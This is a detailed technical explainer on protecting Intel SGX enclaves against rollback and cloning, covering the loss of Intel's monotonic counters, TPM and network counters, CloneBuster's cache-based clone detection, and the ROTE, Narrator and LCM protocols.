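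According to the release notes, the monotonic counter service stopped working with platform software 2.7.100, although Intel officially dates the end of support to SDK 2.9. Calls to the service would already have failed for anyone using version 2.8.

Servers never had the service. Intel's support page states that enclaves on server hardware have no PSE, and the release notes exclude Xeon E3 servers and later ones. The service is missing because servers lack a CSME. In the thread that Jangid__Mohit_Kumar started, an Intel support employee wrote that almost no server platforms, and possibly none, contain one.

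The same employee said Intel decided to remove the service everywhere because servers, the biggest market for SGX, could not offer it. Jangid__Mohit_Kumar asked whether this was a market decision rather than a response to security problems, and the employee confirmed that it was. Intel has published nothing that ties the removal to the slowness and wear that Matetic and colleagues had measured.

This explanation doesn't account for Linux laptops and desktops, which did have a CSME. Intel removed the service from them but kept it on Windows machines with the same hardware. Another forum user, SunnySun, asked about this difference. The support employee also claimed that no platform still had the service, but according to Intel's support pages, the counters remained available on Windows 10. The support pages are the better evidence because they name the package that delivers the service and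 explain how machines receive it.

Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows SDK and platform software by the end of 2026, with a final release in the second half of that year, it says in release notes for its Windows attestation software. Newer desktop and laptop processors lack SGX, so the remaining users have ageing machines.

Linux support for SGX continues, but without the counters. The April 2026 release adds support for a new version of Ubuntu and some security hardening, but does not replace the counter service. The previous release removed Enhanced Privacy ID attestation, which the PSE had needed to obtain its certificate from Intel, so restoring the old service would require redesigning part of it.

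Trusted time disappeared with the counters because the PSE supplied both. A Linux enclave that enforces an expiry date must now get the time from another source.

### What developers use instead

According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, some cloud providers that need trusted time use a remote time server, and some use the TPM for counters. The support employee in the forum suggested that an enclave could get both trusted time and a counter from one encrypted connection to a time server it trusts, if one thinks of a counter as a kind of trusted time.

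A clock cannot replace a counter for detecting rollback. Suppose an enclave restarts at three o'clock and receives a file that it sealed at two. Even with a perfect clock, it cannot determine whether it also sealed a file at half past two. It can use the clock to reject files more than an hour old, but an attacker can still roll it back as often as they like within that hour, and a machine that was off for longer loses its data even without an attack. A counter is useful because it changes only when the enclave saves something, so its value identifies the last save.

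A TPM has monotonic counters, but the enclave cannot reach them directly. According to the support employee, SGX never had a secure path to any TPM. Intel instructs developers to have the enclave call a function in the ordinary application around it, which reads the counter from the TPM and returns the value. The operator controls that application, so if the enclave accepts a number without proof that it came from the TPM, the operator can stop the enclave, restart it with file 7, and report that the counter is at 7 when it is at 8.

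Signed answers close part of the gap. The enclave sends a nonce, the TPM signs the counter's value together with the nonce, and the enclave checks the signature, as in the scheme of Sarmenta and colleagues. Developers have to choose the right command, because of the two TPM commands that Intel's page names for reading the time, only TPM2_GetTime returns a signed result.

The enclave must also verify which chip signed the response. Otherwise the operator can advance a counter in another machine's TPM to 7 and forward the request there, and that TPM will return a genuine signature with the right nonce. The enclave can keep the correct chip's public key in its sealed file, but a newly installed enclave has no file yet and must get the key from a trusted source. Even then, the operator can withhold the chip's responses. Unless the chip restricts who can increment the counter, the operator can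 also increment it to lock the enclave out, but neither attack makes the enclave accept an old file.

A counter inside a chip also stays behind when an enclave moves to another machine, as cloud programs often do. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that hardware counters cannot protect a migrating enclave unless the migration mechanism can transfer them. Its system, TALOS, copies the counter values as part of the enclave's state and ends the process if the destination has not loaded them correctly.

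For these reasons, much recent research uses counters provided over a network. *CRISP* (2024), a system that protects the files of confidential cloud applications, keeps the data in an ordinary file system and can take its counter from any of several outside sources, including ROTE, LCM and a counter service named ADAM-CS. The paper also warns that relying on a trusted remote party made earlier systems considerably slower. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), which covers deliberate and auditable rollback in the cloud, cites similar services and the monotonic counters in Thales's hardware security modules. A network service can keep serving customers who move to another machine, and it does not wear out a laptop's flash memory, but somebody has to run it, and its machines can also crash and restart from old data.

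## Two copies sharing one counter

An enclave can use a counter to check that its saved state is the latest (freshness), but not that it is the only instance using that state (exclusivity). If an operator starts two instances while the payment account's counter is at 7, both find 7 in the file and 7 on the counter, so both correctly accept the file as the latest.

The counter's access rule does not block the second copy, because every copy has the same code and developer. In Jangid and colleagues' mathematical model of SGX, for example, all of a developer's enclaves on one machine can share a counter.

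### One index for two records

BI-SGX, an open-source system for computing on private data in the cloud, shows what can go wrong. A data owner sends an encrypted record to the enclave, which seals it and passes it to an ordinary database. The database stores the record under an index number. A researcher later sends the enclave an index and a function. The enclave fetches the record, unseals it, runs the function, and returns only the result.

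In the original version, the sealed record did not contain its index, so when the enclave requested record 12, the operator could hand over any record. Jangid and colleagues found this flaw with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a system for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule was that requests for the same index should always use the same data. They proposed sealing the index together with the record and taking the index from a monotonic counter, so that no two records could have the same index.

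Briongos and Soriente implemented this fix and then broke it with two instances, E and E′. Suppose the counter is at 7.

1. The operator gives a different record to each instance.
2. E increases the counter to 8, and the operator pauses it.
3. E′ increases the counter to 9.
4. The operator lets both continue. Each now reads the counter and gets 9.
5. Each seals its own record with the number 9.

The enclave will accept either record for index 9, so the operator can choose which one a researcher's function uses each time it runs. Neither record is old or forged. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to take cloning into account in later releases.

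The attack works because the enclave increments the counter in one call and reads it in another. If the increment returned the new value in the same indivisible step, E would get 8 and E′ would get 9. Counters in Jangid and colleagues' model work this way, with a session number that matches each request to its response. A program that takes its index from that response, rather than from a separate read, is safe from this attack.

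However, unique numbers do not stop the payment account from forking. Suppose both instances load the file numbered 7, which holds a balance of 300. E pays out 300, gets the number 8, and seals a balance of zero. E′ pays out 100, gets the number 9, and seals a balance of 200. After a restart, the file numbered 9 matches the counter, and the account has paid out 400 from a balance of 300.

Each instance could catch this by checking, before it pays, that the new counter value is exactly one more than the number in the file it loaded. Both instances need 8. E gets 8 and pays, but E′ gets 9 and does not. This gives each state only one successor, but the counter is now at 9 while the latest file is numbered 8, so the honest customer is locked out. To prevent the lockout, the counter would have to increase only if it still matched the number in the instance's file.

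Even this only covers actions that change the counter. E′ could still answer questions about the balance from its outdated memory. It could check the counter before each answer, but the operator could pause it between the check and the answer. A program that saves no state also has no file number to compare.

### A survey of 72 applications

Briongos, Soriente, Karame and Wilde examined 72 SGX applications to see how many were vulnerable to cloning. They published the results in 2023, and Briongos and colleagues added the details in January 2026. The applications came from two public lists of SGX papers and open-source projects. The researchers left out libraries and frameworks, because an attacker can only clone a specific enclave. They also left out projects without proper design documents, which were 55 of the 148 in the categories they considered.

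For each application, they read the published design and, where available, the source code. They checked whether the enclave sealed its state, and whether an attacker could gain anything by rolling back that state or cloning the enclave. They did not count attacks that only stopped the service.

They judged 14 of the 72 to be vulnerable to cloning. Seven of these save no state, so they are immune to rollback and have nothing for a counter to protect. Four save state without any protection against forking. The remaining three, BI-SGX and the storage systems NeXUS and ShieldStore, use counters that prevent rollback but not cloning.

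Another 11 applications rely on a trusted third party to prevent forks. Nine use a shared ledger, and the other two refer to ROTE. For nearly all the rest, a second copy would give an attacker nothing useful. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable.

An attacker's gain from a second copy depends on the application. Five of the vulnerable applications are databases that lose their contents, or the information needed to check them, when the enclave stops. One of these, Aria, gives each entry its own counter and protects all the counters with a hash tree whose root stays in the enclave's memory. Each instance has its own tree. Suppose two clients share customer records, and the operator connects each client to a different instance. Both instances attest genuine code. If one client updates a record, the other continues to see the old version, even though every counter in both trees is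 correct.

Seven applications, including BI-SGX, save their state for later use. A second instance of one of these applications can also load data that the first sealed before the second started. An operator can start two instances from the same file, let a client change a value through one, and then connect the client to the other. The client assumes that the enclave has crashed and restarted, attests it again, and receives the old value. This has the same effect as a rollback, though the operator has not replayed an old file.

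The last two applications hide who is requesting what. PrivaTube, a video service, sends viewers' requests through an enclave so that the server cannot match a viewer to a film. This works only if many viewers use the same enclave. But the operator can start a separate enclave for each viewer and see which film each enclave requests. Every viewer still gets the right film and notices nothing. Briongos and colleagues point out that Prochlo, a system for collecting anonymous statistics, has the same weakness, although it was not among the 72.

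The share of 14 in 72 is not an estimate for SGX software in general. The lists contain many research prototypes, and 42 of the 72 applications had no complete open-source implementation, so the researchers often had to judge a design from its description. They attacked only one application, BI-SGX. Some of the favourable verdicts may also be wrong. The survey lists the blockchain platform Phala as protected from cloning by its ledger, but Wilde and colleagues found a cloning flaw in the platform.

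### Cloning on blockchains

Combining a TEE with a blockchain does not always prevent forking attacks, even though the blockchain's participants already agree on a single history. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 such designs, from academic proposals to working platforms, and found five vulnerable to forking. Three of these, Phala, Secret Network and Ten, were production systems with previously unknown flaws. CASA's *When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability*, an account of the findings from Ruhr University Bochum, notes that growing investment in cryptocurrencies makes them a lucrative target.

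A ledger prevents forks only in what is recorded on it. An enclave on a blockchain still receives the ledger's contents from its operator, who can show one instance the latest block and keep another at an earlier one. If the instances answer some questions without recording anything on the ledger, the other participants cannot tell that the answers disagree. A register of fresh keys, like Twilight's, prevents this kind of attack.

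*Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes another blockchain that uses Intel's counters to exclude copies. Each participant's enclave draws a random number, and the block with the highest number wins, so running extra copies would give a participant extra draws. The design assumes that an enclave can detect a copy of itself. The paper suggests doing this by having the enclave try to create 256 counters, the most SGX allowed. The attempt fails if another instance already holds them.

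Briongos and colleagues accept that this prevents cloning, but say that it uses every counter on the machine and leaves none for other applications. They may be overstating the problem. Milutinovic and colleagues describe the limit of 256 counters as applying to each enclave identity, and *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* also describes a separate limit of 256 for each enclave. If so, programs with other identities would still have their own counters.

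The method has other drawbacks. If creating a counter takes as long as incrementing one did in Matetic and colleagues' measurements, reserving 256 of them takes between 20 and 64 seconds. It would also use at least 256 of the roughly one million writes that the flash memory can take, so the memory would wear out after about 4,000 starts. Crashes are a worse problem. Counters survive a power failure, so the restarted enclave would find its allowance full and could not tell whether a running copy or the instance that crashed had filled it. Letting the enclave delete the old counters would let a clone delete them too.

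The algorithm in *Proof of Luck* also contains a check with less overhead. Each instance increases a shared counter when it starts and remembers the new value. Before it releases its number, it reads the counter again and stops if the value has changed. If the operator starts E′ while E is still running, E′ increases the counter and E can no longer finish, so only the most recently started instance can produce a result. An operator could still run copies one after another, but each must wait a fixed time before it draws, so extra draws are slow.

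A counter can provide some exclusivity, but only if each instance checks it before every output. Even then, an operator can start a new instance just after the old one has checked. This method also depends on the counter service that Intel has largely withdrawn.

### Copies that meet in the cache

Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster, a clone detector that needs neither a counter nor an outside party. In 2026 Briongos and colleagues still called the other defences against cloning impractical, because they depend on counters that cloud machines lack or on third parties that are hard to find.

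The detector relies on the instances competing for the processor's cache. The cache is divided into many small sets, each of which holds a fixed number of blocks of data (16 on the test machine). When a set is full, a new block pushes out an old one. A program can tell whether its data is still in the cache by timing a read of that data.

1. Each instance fills 12 of the 16 places in certain sets with its own data.
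2. It reads this data over and over and times each read. If it is alone, the data stays in the cache and the reads are fast.
3. If a second instance is running, the two need 24 places in sets that hold 16. They push out each other's data, and both see slow reads.
4. Each instance counts the slow reads in a window of recent ones. If there are too many, it raises an alarm.

The instances must use the same cache sets, and a hostile operating system would try to prevent this. A block's place in the cache depends on its memory address, part of which the enclave chooses and part of which the operating system chooses. The enclave's choice narrows the possibilities to 16 sets, so every instance watches all 16. Briongos and Soriente showed by computer search that the operating system could arrange memory so that the instances never used the same set if they watched fewer than 16.

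An enclave also needs a precise clock to time its reads, and the original version of SGX does not provide one. CloneBuster therefore runs a second thread that only counts upwards, and checks the count before and after each read. SGX 2.0 gives enclaves a precise timer, so the extra thread would be unnecessary there.

The operator cannot avoid detection by running the two instances in turn. In the attack on BI-SGX, E leaves its data in the cache when the operator pauses it. E′ then overwrites that data, and E detects the change when it resumes. E can then leave the record unsealed.

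### Accuracy and cost

Briongos and Soriente tested CloneBuster on a six-core server processor. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every clone and never raises a false alarm. With windows of 1,024 reads, the score was 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 when a video encoder competed for the cache. With the encoder running and windows of at least 64 reads, the detector missed 0.04 percent of clones in the BI-SGX attack and raised false alarms in 0.15 percent of cases without a clone.

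The detector slowed programs by 4 to 5 percent on average. It adds about 800 lines of code to the trusted computing base, which is little compared with an outside service.

These error rates are low enough to guard a short critical step, such as increasing a counter and sealing a record, and Briongos and Soriente recommend running the detector whenever a program reaches such a step. The detector is less suitable for a program that must be the only copy all day. A window of 256 reads takes about 115,000 processor cycles, or some 30 microseconds on the test machine, so a detector running continuously would check more than 30,000 windows a second. On an idle machine, it raised a false alarm in 0.3 percent of windows, which would be roughly 100 false alarms a second. A developer could require several alarms in a row, but would then have to find out how often false alarms come in clusters.

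### Allowing a set number of copies

Some services need several instances, for example to handle more requests. CloneBuster can allow *N* instances and raise an alarm at the next one. Let *W* be the number of places in each cache set and *m* the number that each instance fills. The developer chooses *m* so that

*N × m ≤ W < (N + 1) × m.*

With 16 places and a limit of two instances, *m* can be 6. Two instances fill 12 places without displacing each other's data, but three need 18, so they start to push out each other's data. A cache with 16 places can enforce limits of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 16 this way. For any other limit up to 16, no whole number *m* satisfies the condition.

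Instances can also use the cache to estimate how many of them are running. Each instance starts by filling 12 places. If it detects a clone, it drops to 8 so that two instances can fit, then to 5 so that three can fit, and so on until the interference stops.

Briongos and Soriente tested limits of two to five instances. With windows of 256 reads, the F1 score was between 0.988 and 0.995 on an idle machine, but fell as low as 0.931 when image-processing software ran beside two permitted instances. They did not test higher limits because each instance needs a processor core for its counting thread. With more instances than cores, the timing becomes unreliable, and the enclave should treat this as an attack.

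### What CloneBuster misses

A hostile operating system can easily cause false alarms by writing to the same cache sets. In the tests, the detector always raised a false alarm when the system disturbed more than 768 of the 2,048 monitored blocks. Disturbing fewer than 192 had little effect. The interference did not help hide clones, and the detector still missed less than 1 percent of them. An operator can therefore use false alarms to stop the program, but an operator can always stop the program anyway.

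An alarm also does not determine which instance should continue. Briongos and Soriente leave that choice to the developer and expect most enclaves to halt and notify their owner.

The more serious weakness is that an operator might be able to hide a clone. If the operating system makes the counting thread share a core with other programs, the count rises more slowly, so a slow read can look fast. The published version does not defend against this, although Briongos and Soriente believe the enclave could recognise the strange timings and raise an alarm. They also say it is unclear whether the detector would catch every attacker who interrupts the instances only occasionally. Their conclusion that a malicious operating system cannot run clones undetected is therefore stronger than their analysis supports.

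CloneBuster also has to know the layout of the processor's cache, and a dishonest cloud provider could misreport the processor model. Briongos and Soriente assume that a provider would not risk its reputation by doing so, and say they designed the detector to defend against an intruder who has taken over the operating system, not a malicious provider. The distinction matters when the machine's owner has a motive to run more copies than allowed, as with a software licence.

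The detector looks for instances of exactly the same code. If a developer seals data to their own identity, a newer release of the program can open the same files, and the detector will miss it unless both releases use the same cache sets. Servers with two processors are also a problem. Each processor has its own cache, so two instances on different processors would presumably not disturb each other's data. The test machine had only one processor.

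Instances on different machines share no cache. A file sealed on one machine cannot be unsealed on another, but an enclave that receives its secrets over the network can run on as many machines as its operator can get attested. Detecting or preventing those copies requires the instances to contact a party outside their own machines.

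## Counters kept by other machines (ROTE)

ROTE, by Matetic and colleagues, gives an enclave a counter that the operator cannot wipe by restarting the enclave's machine. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so ROTE keeps the counter on several other machines that are still running. When the enclave saves its state, enclaves on those machines store the new counter value in their own protected memory. After a restart, the enclave retrieves the value from them and compares it with the number in the file that the operator supplies. Every machine in the group stores counters for the others, so ROTE needs no special chip. The counters also do not wear out, and *CRISP* lists the number of writes as unlimited.

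### Application enclaves, rollback enclaves and the group

An application enclave is the developer's own program, such as the payment server. A small ROTE library inside it connects it to a rollback enclave, which runs as a system service on the same machine. The rollback enclaves on all the machines form the group.

Each rollback enclave keeps a table with a counter for every application enclave on its machine. It also has a counter of its own, which it raises whenever an application's counter changes. The other machines store only this one counter, so their work does not grow with the number of applications. If a rollback enclave confirms that its own counter is current, its whole table is current too. Intel's service used the root of its hash tree in much the same way.

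### Two rounds of messages

Suppose the payment account's counter is at 7 and its balance is 300. Its rollback enclave, R, has its own counter at 40. Four other rollback enclaves, A, B, C and D, each store that value. A customer asks to pay 100.

1. The payment enclave asks R to raise its counter. R changes the 7 in its table to 8 and raises its own counter to 41.
2. R signs the 41 and sends it to A, B, C and D.
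3. Each of them stores the 41 and sends back a confirmation, called an echo.
4. When R has enough echoes, it returns each one to its sender.
5. Each sender checks the returned echo against its own record and replies with a final acknowledgement.
6. When R has enough acknowledgements, it seals its table and reports success. The payment enclave seals the new balance of 200 with the number 8 and releases the payment.

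Steps 4 and 5 look redundant, because R already has signed-for proof that the others received the 41. They are necessary because the helpers can restart too. A helper that restarts loses its stored counters and has to ask the rest of the group for them. Suppose R needed only three echoes and no second round:

1. The operator delivers R's message to A and holds back the other three. A stores 41 and sends its echo. The operator then restarts A, which asks B, C and D for R's counter. They still have 40, so A stores 40.
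2. The operator does the same with B, and then with C.
3. R now has three genuine echoes for 41, and the payment goes out. But every helper has 40 in its memory.
4. The operator restarts R and the payment enclave with the files from before the payment. The numbers match, and the balance is 300 again.

The second round stops this attack because a restarted helper has no record of its echo and does not acknowledge it. A helper that does acknowledge has kept the 41 in memory since it sent its echo. R returns the echoes only after it has collected enough of them, so at least three helpers held the 41 when R returned them. Any helper that restarts later will find the 41 among the others. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later system of the same kind, also gives the recovery of restarted machines as the reason for the second round.

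### Reading and restarting

To check a file, the payment enclave unseals it, requests the current counter from R and compares that counter with the one in the file. Before replying, R requests its own counter from the group, because R might itself be running on old data or be one of two instances. R replies only if its table is up to date.

When R restarts, it goes through four steps:

1. It sets up new session keys, the keys that protect its messages to each of the other rollback enclaves, because it has lost the old ones.
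2. It unseals the file that the operator supplies and takes its own counter value from it.
3. It asks the group for this counter. The answers also contain the counters of the other machines, which R needs to store again.
4. It compares the number in the file with the highest value it has received. If they match, it continues. If not, it halts.

ROTE increases the counter before the application seals its new state, so a crash between the two steps can lock the application out, as Niu and colleagues point out. R also seals its own table after the group has accepted the new number. A power cut between those steps would presumably lock out every application on the machine, including those that were not saving anything. In *Engraft*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) built a different in-memory store for their system, partly because they judged that ROTE does not offer recovery from such crashes.

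### How large the group must be

The size of the group depends on two numbers its designer chooses. The first, *f*, is how many machines an attacker may have compromised by breaking the processor's protection, so that their rollback enclaves can give false answers. The second, *u*, is how many of the other machines may be unreachable or restarting at any time, by accident or because the operator is blocking them. Let *n* be the number of machines that store a counter, and let *q* be the quorum, the number of those machines that must answer before R accepts a result.

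An update has to succeed even if *u* machines do not answer, so R can wait for at most

*q = n − u*

answers. When R later reads the counter, it also waits for *q* answers, possibly from a different set of machines. Two sets of *q* machines out of *n* have at least 2*q* − *n* machines in common. Up to *f* of these may give false answers, so the sets must share at least *f* + 1 for R to hear from one honest machine that stored the latest value:

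*2q − n ≥ f + 1*

Replacing *q* with *n* − *u* gives *n* ≥ *f* + 2*u* + 1. The smallest group that works therefore has

*n = f + 2u + 1 and q = f + u + 1,*

and any two quorums overlap in exactly *f* + 1 machines or more.

To tolerate one compromised machine and one unreachable one, the group needs four machines and a quorum of three, so any two quorums share at least two machines. Suppose A, B and C store 41 while D is cut off and still has 40. R then restarts, and the operator blocks C, so R gets answers only from A, B and D. If A is compromised, it can report 40. D also reports 40, and only B reports 41. R takes the highest value, so it rejects the old file, which a majority vote would have accepted. If a compromised machine reported too high a number, R might reject a good file, but an operator can stop R in simpler ways.

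Three machines would not be enough. If one of them may be unreachable, R can wait for only two answers. Suppose A and B store 41, and later B and C answer. C still has 40, and if B is compromised, it can answer 40 too.

An attacker who has compromised a machine can also stop it from responding. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, points out that *u* must therefore be at least *f*, so the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines. Machines without TEEs have the same minimum when some of them can behave arbitrarily and message delays have no known limit. The post proves that enclaves without lasting memory cannot do better, because an operator can have an enclave deal with one party, restart it, and have it deal with another with no memory of the first exchange.

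### Second instances under ROTE

If the operator starts a second rollback enclave, R′, on R's machine, R′ has to join the group by setting up new session keys. Narrator adopted this mechanism from ROTE, and Niu and colleagues describe the session key as the enclave's identity. The other machines now use the keys they share with R′, so R can no longer communicate with them. Only the newest instance works, and it still needs the latest file to start, so the operator only causes an interruption.

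Copies of the application enclave are harder to deal with, because two instances, E and E′, can share a ROTE counter just as they can share a local one. ROTE lets an application read its counter at any time, so E′ can detect that E has incremented it. But E can still increment the counter after E′ checks it and before E′ produces its output.

Narrator closes part of this gap. It stores a digest, a hash that identifies a particular state and input, instead of a number. To update, the application enclave sends the digests of its current and next states. The local Narrator enclave rejects the update if the first digest is not the latest on record. After E has updated its state, an update from E′ returns an error and changes nothing, so the honest customer is not locked out.

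Neither system limits the number of machines that run a program. Each rollback enclave keeps the table for the applications on its own machine. If an operator starts the same program on a second machine, the program gets a new entry there with an empty history. If the program receives its secrets over the network, both copies can run with fresh state. ROTE protects each copy's history, but someone else has to decide how many machines may run a copy.

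### What "all or nothing" means

Matetic and colleagues claim that the only way to violate integrity under ROTE is to reset all the participating machines to their initial state. An attacker who restarts one machine, or several in turn, cannot restore an old account balance, because the remaining machines still store the current counter. If too many machines are down at once, there is no quorum, and the applications stop. Resetting the whole group would undo the history of every application in it, and users would probably notice that every account had returned to its opening balance.

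How much this protects depends on who runs the machines. An intruder who has taken over one server cannot reset the others, but a cloud provider that owns all of them can. A power cut across a data centre also clears every machine's memory. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), a paper on a service that manages secrets for enclaves, describes ROTE's protection as less robust than the processor platform's own counters, which survive a loss of power.

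### Speed at different distances

In a local network, ROTE adds only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each state update, compared with 80 to 250 for Intel's counters. Matetic and colleagues measured groups of two to four machines, where both updates and reads took less than 2.6 milliseconds. They also simulated local groups of up to 20 machines, where the times stayed below about 3 milliseconds.

ROTE is much slower when the machines are far apart. With two to six machines in different parts of the world, the measured times ranged from the low hundreds of milliseconds to more than a second. At the upper end of that range, ROTE is slower than the hardware counters it was meant to replace.

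Machines in one building respond quickly, but they share a power supply and probably an operator, either of which could reset the whole group. Machines in different countries with different owners are much harder to reset together, but the network delay would limit a payment server to a few updates a second. That delay would be acceptable for a service that counts PIN guesses.

### Forming the group only once

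The quorum arithmetic holds only within one group. Suppose the operator forms two groups, with genuine rollback enclaves in both, and connects E to one and E′ to the other. E pays out 300, E′ pays out 100, and each records the change with its own group. Every counter is correct and all quorums within each group overlap, but the account has still forked. Niu and colleagues make the same point about their own system, noting that each group can store a different state if applications can connect to more than one.

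So with ROTE, somebody still has to determine whether a second copy exists, but for the group rather than for the application. They have to do this far less often, because a group forms once, while an application enclave may restart every day.

In ROTE, a trusted administrator sets up the group. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and worries about intruders, because its staff can do the set-up before any attack. It is much weaker when the operator is the suspect, because a software licensee or cloud provider that appoints the administrator can have them form two groups. An outside administrator solves this, but the customer must then trust a third party, which many users of enclaves wanted to avoid.

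A group that starts out unique can split later. Niu and colleagues found that an attacker could use ROTE's restart protocol to create two systems running in parallel, each able to serve applications. Under their repair, before a member of the group accepts a restarted enclave, it must contact the other members and receive enough replies to confirm that it still belongs to the group itself. Without this check, old instances that had lost their place could presumably keep admitting restarted enclaves until together they formed a second group.

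### Narrator's use of a blockchain

Narrator replaces the administrator with a blockchain. The obvious approach would be to record every state update on the chain, but Niu and colleagues put the wait for a Bitcoin transaction at up to an hour and the average fee at $1.60. Narrator uses the chain only when the group forms:

1. One of Narrator's enclaves acts as leader. It and each of the others attest to one another and set up encrypted connections. The cloud provider may choose the leader, because the choice does not affect security.
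2. Every enclave generates a key pair, and the leader sends the full list of public keys to all of them.
3. Each enclave calculates an identifier from its sealing key and searches the blockchain for it. If the identifier is already there, the enclave stops.
4. Otherwise it writes a record to the blockchain, containing the identifier and a hash of the list of keys. It starts work only when it receives proof that the chain has accepted the record.

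The shared sealing key otherwise helps attackers, but here it makes a second instance on the same processor calculate the same identifier as the first and find the name taken. If the operator hides the existing record in step 3 by supplying an old copy of the blockchain, the chain itself will still reject the second attempt to register the name in step 4.

An enclave that crashes during step 4, after the chain has accepted its record but before the proof arrives, can never join a group on that machine because it looks exactly like a second instance. Niu and colleagues accept this because the step happens only once, when there is no saved state to lose.

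Narrator needs a blockchain on which a known committee agrees on each block and signs it, so that an enclave can verify the signatures and nobody can reverse the block later. Its guarantee holds as long as less than a third of the committee is dishonest. Bitcoin does not meet this requirement, because a block that looks final can still drop out of the chain. Each record names a machine, so the blockchain prevents two groups from using the same machine. An operator with more hardware can still form another group on other machines and start the same programs there from scratch.

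Narrator also needs fewer than 3*f* + 1 machines. It can tolerate two failures with five machines because it assumes that nobody has broken the processors' protection and that at most a minority of the enclaves are down. A Decentralized Thoughts post gives two conditions for a group this small. Each enclave must take a new key whenever it restarts, so that it counts as a newcomer, and everyone must agree on which keys are valid. The post calls this agreement fragile because every reboot changes the set of valid keys. If too many machines reboot together, the system halts or has to return to the outside authority that set it up.

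### Narrator's speed

Narrator handled about 5,900 state updates a second with five enclaves on a local network. Niu and colleagues calculated 231 a second for ROTE under the same conditions and 81 for a TPM counter. They describe Narrator's gain over ROTE as thirtyfold, but their figures give a ratio of about 25.

Almost all of this gain comes from handling requests in batches. Narrator's basic version, which handles one request at a time, also reached 231 a second. The faster version collects up to 60 requests from different applications, records them together, and sends the second round of messages for one batch along with the first round for the next. Each update takes slightly longer this way. Batching greatly helps a cloud machine that runs many applications, but it would do little for a single payment account that has to finish one payment before starting another. Niu and colleagues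 acknowledge that ROTE could use batches too.

Narrator's more important advantage over ROTE is that it recovers from crashes. The application enclave seals its state and the new request, then records the digest, and only then carries out the request. If the power fails, it repeats the same request, as in Memoir. Recovery can fail in the rare case where one of Narrator's own enclaves crashes and recovers several times without completing an update. The group can then end up with two candidate digests for that enclave, in which case the enclave refuses to continue.

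Niu and colleagues ran their tests on four desktop computers, so when they ran five enclaves, at least two shared a machine. They did not implement the blockchain part, so they did not measure the step that is supposed to keep the group unique.

Real services also have to replace group members when machines fail or are retired. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a paper on processing private data inside groups of TEEs, notes that ROTE has no mechanism for this and calls one critical for production systems. *CRISP* cites ROTE's complexity as an obstacle to wide adoption. Network counters still add enough overhead that designers limit their use. *Chimera* uses Narrator-Pro, a successor to Narrator, only for a small amount of data that seldom changes, and ordinary requests do not go through the counter.

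## Clients that remember the history (LCM)

ROTE keeps an enclave's counter on other machines, which somebody has to run. Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, relies on the enclave's own users instead. Each user's device, or client, stores a short record of the last reply it received and sends it with its next request. The enclave compares this record with its own record for that client. If the operator has restarted the enclave from an old file, some clients will have records of replies that the file does not contain, and the enclave halts when one of those clients sends its next request.

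LCM needs no counter hardware or helper machines, and a power cut at the data centre does not erase the clients' records. It suits people who share a service and trust one another, such as three colleagues with a joint payment account.

### One request, step by step

An administrator attests the enclave, then gives the enclave and all the clients a shared key for their messages. Besides this key, each client stores only three values, however long the history becomes: the sequence number of its last request, a hash of the whole history up to that request, and the stable sequence number, which shows how much of the history other clients have confirmed.

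For each client, the enclave also keeps the number of the last reply the client acknowledged, the number of its last request, and the hash after that request.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol ask for the account balance in requests 1, 2 and 3, and each receives the answer 300. Alice then asks to pay 300.

1. Alice's client encrypts the request together with her name, the number 1 and the hash h1, which came with her last reply.
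2. The operator passes the message to the enclave. The enclave decrypts it and finds the same number and hash in its record for Alice. The match also confirms that Alice received her last reply.
3. The enclave gives the request the number 4, makes the payment, and adds a link to a chain of hashes, in which each hash covers the one before:

*h4 = Hash(h3 || request || 4 || Alice)*

4. It updates its record for Alice, calculates the stable sequence number, and gives the operator an encrypted copy of its state to save.
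5. It sends Alice the result, the number 4, the hash h4, the stable sequence number, and her previous hash, h1.
6. Alice's client checks that h1 is the hash it sent, which ties the reply to this request. It then stores 4 and h4.

Memoir used a similar chain but kept the latest hash in the machine's protected memory, whereas in LCM the clients keep it. Changing or leaving out any earlier request would change every later hash, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a history of any length. The check in step 2 also stops the operator from delivering Alice's payment request twice, because after the first delivery the enclave's record for her contains 4 and h4.

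### A fork with three clients

Now suppose the operator kept the file saved after request 3 and uses it to start a second instance, E′. The operator sends Alice's and Bob's requests to the original instance, E, and Carol's to E′.

On E, Alice's payment of 300 is request 4, and the balance falls to zero. On E′, Carol's payment of 100 is also request 4, and it leaves a balance of 200. Each instance accepts its request because all the records match up to request 3. The account has now paid out 400 from a balance of 300, and nobody can detect this yet.

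Later the operator passes Carol's next request to E. Her client sends the number 4 and the hash from E′. E's record for Carol contains 3 and h3, so E halts. E′ also halts if Alice's next request reaches it.

The operator could try to avoid the mismatch by delivering Carol's payment request to both instances, so that E also has a recent record for her. By ordering requests carefully, the operator can make the two sequence numbers agree, but the hashes will still differ because the two chains contain different requests.

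Bob has sent nothing since request 2. Both instances have the same record for him, so the operator can still route his requests to either one. His first request after the fork ties him to whichever instance answers it.

LCM detects a rollback in the same way. If the operator restarts E from the file saved after request 3, the enclave serves Bob and Carol as though Alice had never paid. It halts only when Alice sends another request. A counter would expose the old file as soon as the enclave restarted.

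### Fork-linearizability

The formal name for LCM's guarantee is fork-linearizability. Mazières and Shasha introduced the idea in 2002 for files stored on untrusted servers, and Cachin, shelat and Shraer (2007), in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, gave it a precise definition. Under ordinary linearizability, operations appear to happen one at a time, in an order that respects real time, and all clients see the same order. Fork-linearizability allows this order to split into branches. Each client still sees a linearizable history, and if two clients both see a certain operation, they have seen exactly the same operations before it. Write πi for the history that client i sees, and πi|o for the part of it up to operation o. Then

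*πi|o = πj|o for every operation o that is in both πi and πj.*

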